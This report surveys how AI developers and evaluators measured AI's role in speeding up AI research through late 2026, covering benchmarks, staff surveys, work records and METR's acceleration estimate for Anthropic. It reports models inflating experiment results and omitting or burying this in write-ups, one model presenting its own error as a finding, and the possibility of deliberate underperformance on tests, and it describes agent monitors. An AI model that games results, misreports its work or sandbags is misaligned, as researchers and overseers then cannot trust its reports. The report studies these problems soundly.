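Two outside analysts have checked the statistics. One of them, Fithian (2026), analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

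*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how uncertainty in the human task times affects METR's results. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its estimate for any one model, which makes the results more useful to forecasters than to a lab deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

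Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR updated its tests in November. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

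Adding longer tasks extends the scale but also makes it less certain. Timing experts on such tasks is slow and expensive, so METR has to estimate more of the human completion times.

### Tests closer to a lab's own research

Researchers spend much of their day working out why something failed. In Anthropic's CoBench, models diagnose research problems the company has already solved, so graders can compare each diagnosis with a known answer. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic's threshold for a model that could replace its research staff is 85%.

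OpenAI has used a similar test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, since 2025. It consists of 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. Models get the code and records from the time and have to explain what went wrong.

Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5. Two more gains of that size would take a model past 85%, but extrapolating is risky because Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview. Either the test is noisy or skill at diagnosis does not rise in step with general ability. AInauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests* also finds the 62.8% hard to interpret, because Anthropic owns the test and scores it. In each case, a person had already noticed the problem and decided it was worth solving.

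*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight problems such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. These skills are part of what researchers call "research taste", which also includes picking worthwhile problems, a skill *TasteVal* does not test. To keep taste separate from coding skill, the model under test only describes its experiments in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results.

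Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, using the same coding model but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip. The best human attempt on each problem became the baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be slight or more than fourfold. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

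The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computation they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The rates can differ even though they come from the same attempts, because progress is slow towards the end of a 40-hour attempt. A model that ends up only somewhat better than an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The first rate matters more to a lab that mainly lacks chips for experiments, and the second to a lab that needs better results than anyone can get at present.

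Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They used an AI model to classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. A check of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts found none either. The human experts also invented nothing by this standard, so the result does not prove that models cannot invent. The experts adjusted a known recipe in 20% of their submissions, combined known components in 72%, and modified a component in 8%. The problems evidently reward skilful use of existing methods, at least within 40 hours of computation.

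Experts were better than Fable 5.1 at deciding which results to believe. The strongest experts first reran the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in this way.

That weakness had serious effects in an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent new techniques. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training run. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen. The two models had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from coming up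 with ideas to analysing the results.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, apparently by copying earlier methods. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye accounted for this. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance variation make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own reruns entirely.

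The SDPO paper was probably in newer models' training data, but they still could not match its results. Fable 5 could not match them even when given the paper's text. Implementing a difficult idea was therefore also an obstacle, even when the model did not have to come up with it.

This was a demanding comparison, because a published technique is a success selected from many human projects, most of which would not have matched it either. The test also covered only one technique. But the misleading write-ups are a problem however demanding the comparison was. If researchers have to check every result an AI reports, they lose much of the time it saves them.

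Epoch has also tested AI models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October, the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

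Hong and colleagues warn that this result does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned most of their marks on the easier requirements. The researchers would have rejected or revised every output if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

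Hong repeated the trial in November with six models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's capability index. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

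### Saturation and what labs can rule out

A test becomes saturated when models score so high that it can no longer measure further improvement. If a test has 20 problems and a model solves 19, a much better model can solve only one more.

A test can stop being useful for a safety policy well before that. Once a model passes the cut-off, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on Anthropic's research suite, the test can no longer rule out the capability, even if it still distinguishes good models from better ones.

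A lab can respond by writing harder tests, as Anthropic has done with CoBench. Model 2 scored 62.8%, far below the 85% mark, so if Anthropic chose that mark well, the model cannot yet replace Anthropic's research staff. This is useful evidence about the replacement route to Anthropic's threshold, but it has little bearing on the acceleration route, which does not require full replacement.

Harder tests also take a lot of time and money. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that they spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each TasteVal problem. At $9,123 per attempt, one attempt by each of the 24 experts would cost about $219,000. If the best models' efficiency does double every three months, they would reach a cut-off set at twice their present level in just three months.

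Jaffe and Sherburn tried to prevent saturation by choosing problems whose best possible score is far beyond what experts achieve, so their test can keep measuring improvement long after models overtake people. But it doesn't give labs a cut-off, because nobody has established what compute multiplier corresponds to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. That multiplier would depend on how much of the pace comes from experiments like those in TasteVal.

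### How far to trust the scores

Most of these tests provide a number to improve, while a researcher at a lab often has to decide what counts as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the effect of this difference by hiding the scoring rule on four TasteVal problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their own scores. Still, it suggests that much of the models' apparent skill depends on having a reliable score to aim at. Both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so clear scoring may affect the trend over time less than it affects the level.

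OpenAI's records of its own work support the same conclusion. In November, the company reported that its agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegate to them, measured by how long a person would take (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

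A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would correspond to a 50% time horizon of roughly that length. More than half a year earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models differ, OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate, and they may have a stricter standard for finished work. But a gap this wide is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do half of a researcher's two-day assignments.

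Where no objective score exists, testers have to rely on human judgement, and experts don't always agree. Anthropic's TASTE, a separate project from TasteVal, tests whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Across 92 pairs of proposals, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated rate for other human researchers was 77%, so even a model with excellent judgement might not score much higher.

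The choice of tasks can bias results in either direction. CoBench contains only problems that Anthropic solved, so it leaves out those that its staff could not solve and those that nobody noticed. TasteVal includes only problems that passed its designers' checks and could be scored quickly and consistently, which favours the kind of work that AI does best. Epoch's work trial has the opposite bias, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. This makes it less striking that no model met the standard on any of the remaining tasks. A better measure of automation would keep such tasks and count how many the staff have handed over to AI.

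Poor elicitation, meaning a failure to get a model's best performance, makes scores too low. Jaffe and Sherburn made only limited efforts to improve the software around their models. When they forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. An expert's attempt cost far more, about 30 times as much as an AI's, and a lab that spent as much on its model as on a researcher might get considerably better results. Any ability missed this way is a serious problem for a lab trying to show that a model lacks it, because the lab may declare the model safe after a cheap attempt.

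Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that splitting the work between two models hurt their performance. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it only chose the experiments and 0.80 when it did all the work itself, a difference well within the margin of error.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could already distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people. Research tests are probably easy to recognise because they have fixed budgets, tidy instructions and scoring programs. A model could deliberately do badly to avoid stronger precautions, and its low score would look the same as a weak model's.

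Cheating for a higher score is easier to detect than holding back. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor search every attempt for forbidden shortcuts, then checked what it flagged by hand. The auditor found none in the final submissions of the current leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn credit this partly to careful instructions and problem design. In Epoch's invention test, however, both models inflated their results, and their reasoning showed that they knew it. An audit cannot reveal the true ability of a model that holds back, but a lab can compare the model's scores with the work it does for staff every day. Mediocre scores from a model that achieves a lot in daily use would be a reason to distrust the test.

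## Can staff surveys and work records show how much AI speeds up research?

A lab can learn how useful a model is in daily work by asking its staff or by counting what they and their AI agents produce. By autumn 2026, both kinds of evidence indicated that AI was doing a large share of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither reliably showed how much faster the work was going. People are poor judges of their own speed, and the outputs that are easiest to count, such as lines of code, can grow much faster than useful results.

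Anthropic relied on its staff's judgement in early 2026 because its tests were becoming too easy for its latest model. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the cut-off on one internal research suite and saturated or nearly saturated most tasks in another. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic still judged that the model was far from automating all of the company's AI research, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to show with concrete evaluations. Staff could comment on the parts of the job that the tests left out.

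### The survey behind the February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent). A yes meant the respondent thought the probability was above 50%. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure and maintenance roles.

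Anthropic reported that nobody said yes. Staff found that the model had trouble handling long, ambiguous assignments and revising its plans in response to new information. They also found that it lacked taste and the knowledge of the organisation needed to weigh priorities.

The same staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. The highest estimate (eightfold) was about six times the lowest (1.3-fold). Some of this spread may be real, since AI helps more with some jobs than others, but 16 people are too few to tell how much.

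METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report in May 2026 and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. A researcher who put the chance of replacement at 45% and one who considered it impossible would both have answered no, so all the respondents could have answered no even if many were very concerned.

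Anthropic had also counted the one missing answer as a no, which left 15 real answers. Even if 18% of Anthropic's technical staff would have answered yes, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20. The miscount barely changes this calculation, but it is a worrying error in a safety argument that relied on so few people.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before fully automating it. The staff's own productivity estimates made this possibility hard to dismiss, and a better survey would not have resolved the objection.

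METR based its agreement that the risk was very low on evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. For future surveys, it recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning.

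### Self-reports and measured speed

METR was sceptical partly because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The best-known example of a gap between perceived and actual speed comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large projects they already knew well. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task, so each developer worked under both conditions and differences in skill did not distort the comparison.

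Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, a 1.25-fold speedup, but their working time had actually risen by 19%, which means they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. They had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in February 2026, their median estimate of a twofold gain would correspond to a true gain of about 1.3-fold. This correction is rough because the people, tools and projects were all different. But the developers' error shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, even just after finishing the work.

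The slowdown no longer holds, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026 and found that newer models materially speed up developers. METR also found that its trial method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it unaided. This removed the tasks on which AI probably helped most, so the true speedup was likely larger than it appeared in the raw data.

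Many developers had also begun running AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. Suppose a developer normally finishes one task an hour. With AI, she works on four tasks side by side and finishes them all after two hours. Each task took twice as long from start to finish, but she completed twice as many tasks per hour.

METR's follow-up trial produced a different result, and it probably understated how much AI was helping developers by 2026, whereas developers had overestimated that help in 2025. METR has since explored other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' logs. In a later pilot, it gave participants a fixed fine-tuning task, which stopped them from holding back the tasks best suited to AI but covered only one kind of work.

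### Later surveys

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked them to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. AI makes many small jobs easy enough to be worth doing for the first time, and counting all the labour those jobs would once have required would exaggerate the gain.

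Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold, but thought it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff did their core work several times faster. If the respondents overestimated by as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the median would fall to about 2.7-fold, which would still be a large labour uplift.

The median rose from twofold in February to fourfold in March, but Anthropic surveyed different groups of employees about different models each time, so the rise does not mean that productivity doubled in a month. The larger sample makes the March median more precise, but it does not correct an error that most respondents share.

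Surveys asking whether AI can replace researchers have also still been small. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an internal survey of 18 researchers, one of whom thought Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist. One of 18 is statistically indistinguishable from none of 16. Todd thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain how capable Mythos Preview was.

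An outside evaluator can learn more from staff by questioning them and comparing their answers with other records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees during an 11-week investigation that ended in October. METR also examined employee surveys, staffing data, training compute and the performance of unreleased models, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace.

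### Code, agent hours and experiments

Work records avoid some of the problems with self-reports because nobody has to remember or guess how much they produced. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Claude's share was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025.

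The amount of code merged per engineer at Anthropic also rose. After staying flat from 2021 to 2024, it began climbing in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models began to work independently for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

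Company-wide averages can also change because a company hires different people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by following the same employees over time, and found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a company average but weaker than a randomised trial, since people may adopt a tool just as they start a project that suits it.

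Anthropic and OpenAI also count how long their agents work. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. OpenAI published a similar figure for its research organisation in September. 龙玥, in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that until June, the research organisation's agents ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday.

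These ratios show how heavily the labs use agents, but not how much the agents get done. In an hour, an agent may do a day's work or pursue an approach that fails. Anthropic's higher ratio also doesn't mean that it has automated more than OpenAI, because its ratio covers interactive agents across the whole company, while OpenAI's covers only its research organisation.

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research progress than the amount of code or agent hours. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. OpenAI does not credit agents with the whole increase, because its computing power also grew substantially over that period, which could have let researchers run more experiments even without better agents.

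OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves the choice of tasks to people. Agents' work grew in every category of research activity that OpenAI tracked, from writing code to communicating findings. High-level decisions, such as what to work on and when to stop, remained a very small part of that work.

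Work records can also give some evidence of how good AI's judgement is. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real Claude Code sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5's proposal was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

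Anthropic picked moments when people made poor choices, so these results do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative because every model faced the same situations, though Anthropic used one Claude model to grade the others.

### Why more code need not mean more progress

The growth in code is twice as large as even the staff's own estimate of their productivity gain. Amdahl's law explains part of the difference, because writing code is only one part of research. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The coding then takes 5% of her original working time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 65% as long, an overall speedup of about 1.5 times.

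An employee who saves time with AI could write even more code, but somebody has to use that code. At Anthropic, human attention has become the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees now build tools to keep track of their agents and spend time monitoring them. AI created this extra work, and a simple count of code or agent hours does not subtract it.

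An eightfold rise also means that seven-eighths of the code an engineer merges today is in addition to the 2024 amount. How much this extra code adds to progress depends on what it does. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the company gained a useful repair that it had thought would take too much labour, rather than saving four years of planned work.

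Code quality also matters. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. Code that works but is hard to understand can slow down people who build on it later. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer check proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Counting lines of code misses both the slowdown from hard-to-understand code and the benefit of automated review, so it can overstate AI's contribution in some ways and understate it in others.

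OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. Work records alone cannot show how much these bottlenecks slow progress.

### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of measurements that other labs could adopt. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic published them days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

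For the research measurement, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does it with no human involvement. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a tree with 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader assigned the automation levels.

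As of August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

This index is more informative than the share of code that Claude writes because it covers the whole research process and distinguishes tasks Claude helps with from tasks it leads. Anthropic can also repeat the measurement to see whether people's role is shrinking. But the index doesn't measure speed, so it rises when people hand a task to Claude even if the task takes just as long as before. Outsiders also have to trust Claude's grading of its own contribution, though outside evaluators could regrade a sample of the tasks. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data to monitor metrics such as this one.

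Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Todd extrapolated the index to estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. OpenAI's records give some reason to doubt this, because its agents have taken on much less planning than coding. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes it hard to be confident that the remaining work will stay with humans for long.

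The oversight measurement covers two kinds of monitoring. One system checks agents' actions before they happen and can block or change them. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in a month. The rate could be low because Claude rarely attempts dangerous actions or because the system misses most of them, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

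Another system examines what agents have already done. Each week it marks about 100,000 transcripts for further checks and passes the roughly 50 most serious, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers. This may be a sensible use of their time if the automated ranking is good, but the company's oversight then depends heavily on AI systems to decide what people look at.

For the compute measurement, Anthropic recorded how it divided its chips between AI development and safety research in one week of July. It cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of the chips does not represent its share of the company's effort. One week is also a short sample, because the split can change when a large training run starts or finishes. The measurement's main advantage is that outsiders could check it, which they could hardly do with a staff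 member's estimate of their own productivity. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

### What a fuller set of measurements would include

Six months earlier, Chan and colleagues had proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects on progress and oversight. They argued that no single metric would be enough, but that several could make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, if a lab used AI for more high-stakes decisions and also found more defects in AI-generated work, the two trends together would be more alarming than either alone.

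The labs now publish figures related to many of these metrics, though the figures often cover only a small part of what Chan and colleagues had in mind.

| Proposed metric | What it could show | Related evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Scores from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | How much AI changes actual performance | METR's trials, mostly outside the labs |
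| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think they work | Anthropic's surveys |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much influence AI has over important choices | OpenAI's breakdown of agents' work, which shows little planning |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work still needs people | Ratios of agent hours to human hours, a partial substitute |
| Retrospectives on oversight | Which errors got past reviewers | Anthropic's analysis of bugs behind past incidents |
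| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems undermine their developers' control | Anthropic's rate of blocked actions, a partial substitute |
| Researcher headcount | Whether a lab needs fewer people | Staffing data that Anthropic shared with METR |
| Distribution of compute | Which activities get the chips | Anthropic's figures for one week |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | The value of OpenAI researchers' agent use, a partial substitute |

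The metrics work best together, as the entry on capital shows. At OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and for the heaviest-using tenth of researchers the figure was more than $7,000. Spending on this scale suggests that machines are taking over a growing part of the work. But capital's share would also rise if a lab paid for a larger training run, so we also need data on headcount and how researchers spend their time to tell whether AI is replacing labour.

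Data on how researchers spend their time would be especially helpful for estimating acceleration. If a lab knew how many hours its staff spent on coding, choosing experiments, waiting for results and checking AI's work, it could see which activities now took less time and which limited the pace of research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these data take more effort to collect than headcount or compute figures, and suggest that outside organisations build time-tracking software to collect them.

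They also want companies to compare the speedup in safety research with the speedup in research that makes models more capable. Companies could do this easily by asking both groups the same survey questions and reporting the answers separately. Anthropic's fourfold median combines its research teams, so it does not show whether safety researchers gained as much as their colleagues.

Some of these figures would be commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the November assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, and that these might be published only as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect companies' secrets but could hide a sharp acceleration at a single lab.

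## Is AI progress itself speeding up?

Surveys and work records describe activity inside a lab, but acceleration can be measured more directly by scoring each new model and checking whether scores rise faster than they used to. By November 2026, two such measurements pointed to a speedup. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. OpenAI's figures showed that its base models, which have been through only the first main stage of training, were getting better at predicting text far faster than in previous years. The size of the speedup is uncertain, and how much of it AI has caused is even less certain.

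### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, therefore combines many benchmarks (37, by Todd's count) into one score.

Item response theory, the method behind such an index, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, using only the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that Epoch put on the same scale as the ECI. It can be written as:

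P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the question, and s is how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. METR fits a curve of the same shape for time horizons, but it bases difficulty on how long people take, while here difficulty comes from the models' results.

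Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. The formula can still place them all on one scale, as long as their results overlap. Here is an invented example with two models and three benchmarks, treating each benchmark as one item:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 27% | not tested |
| Newer model | not tested | 73% | 27% |

Let s be 1 throughout, and let Benchmark 1 have a difficulty of 0. The older model scores 73% on Benchmark 1, so its ability is 1. It scores 27% on Benchmark 2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. The newer model scores 73% on Benchmark 2, so its ability is 3. It scores 27% on Benchmark 3, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. Although the models have only Benchmark 2 in common, the formula can predict that the newer one would score about 95% on Benchmark 1. With real data, a computer searches for the abilities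 and difficulties that best predict all the results at once.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If those were the two models in the example, each unit of ability would equal 10 points. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

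### From scores to acceleration

To measure acceleration, analysts plot scores against dates, fit one line to an earlier period and another to a later one, and divide the later slope by the earlier. Suppose an index rises from 130 to 150 in 16 months, or 15 points a year, and then gains 28.5 points in the next 12 months. The ratio is 28.5 / 15, or 1.9, so the last year's gain would have taken nearly 23 months at the old rate.

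Changing the index's zero point or unit does not change this ratio. According to Todd, Anthropic made a scaling mistake when it set a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, so scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, are too high to compare directly with Epoch's. A mistake only in scaling would not affect the ratio of two AECI slopes.

The ratio depends on a point representing the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which isn't guaranteed. Near the top of a benchmark, small changes in score correspond to large changes in ability. When s is 1, a rise from 99% to 99.5% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can distort the result. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

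Single scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.5 an ECI of 149.9, with a confidence interval from 146.6 to 152.6. At 15 points a year, that interval spans almost five months of progress, so two or three models are too few to show that the slope has changed.

AI progress sped up before anyone credited AI agents with the acceleration. The best ECI score has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted later models' results, usually six months ahead. For the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index, the best overall choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and labs train them heavily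 with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Epoch checked that more frequent releases were not making progress look faster than it was. But the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure uses a test that allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Progress on it did not accelerate, though it had little data from before reasoning models. The 2024 speedup shows that a new training method can roughly double the pace of progress on a capability index with little or no automation of research, so acceleration in the 2026 data may not be a sign of automated research.

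### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure acceleration at a single lab is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw internal data that covered both main stages of training and included forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

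METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that, on well-specified tasks, the company's models were probably getting better at roughly double the earlier pace. The published evidence is mainly the AECI. METR estimated that the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

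Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. This range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval, which covers only the random error in one analysis. METR itself said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

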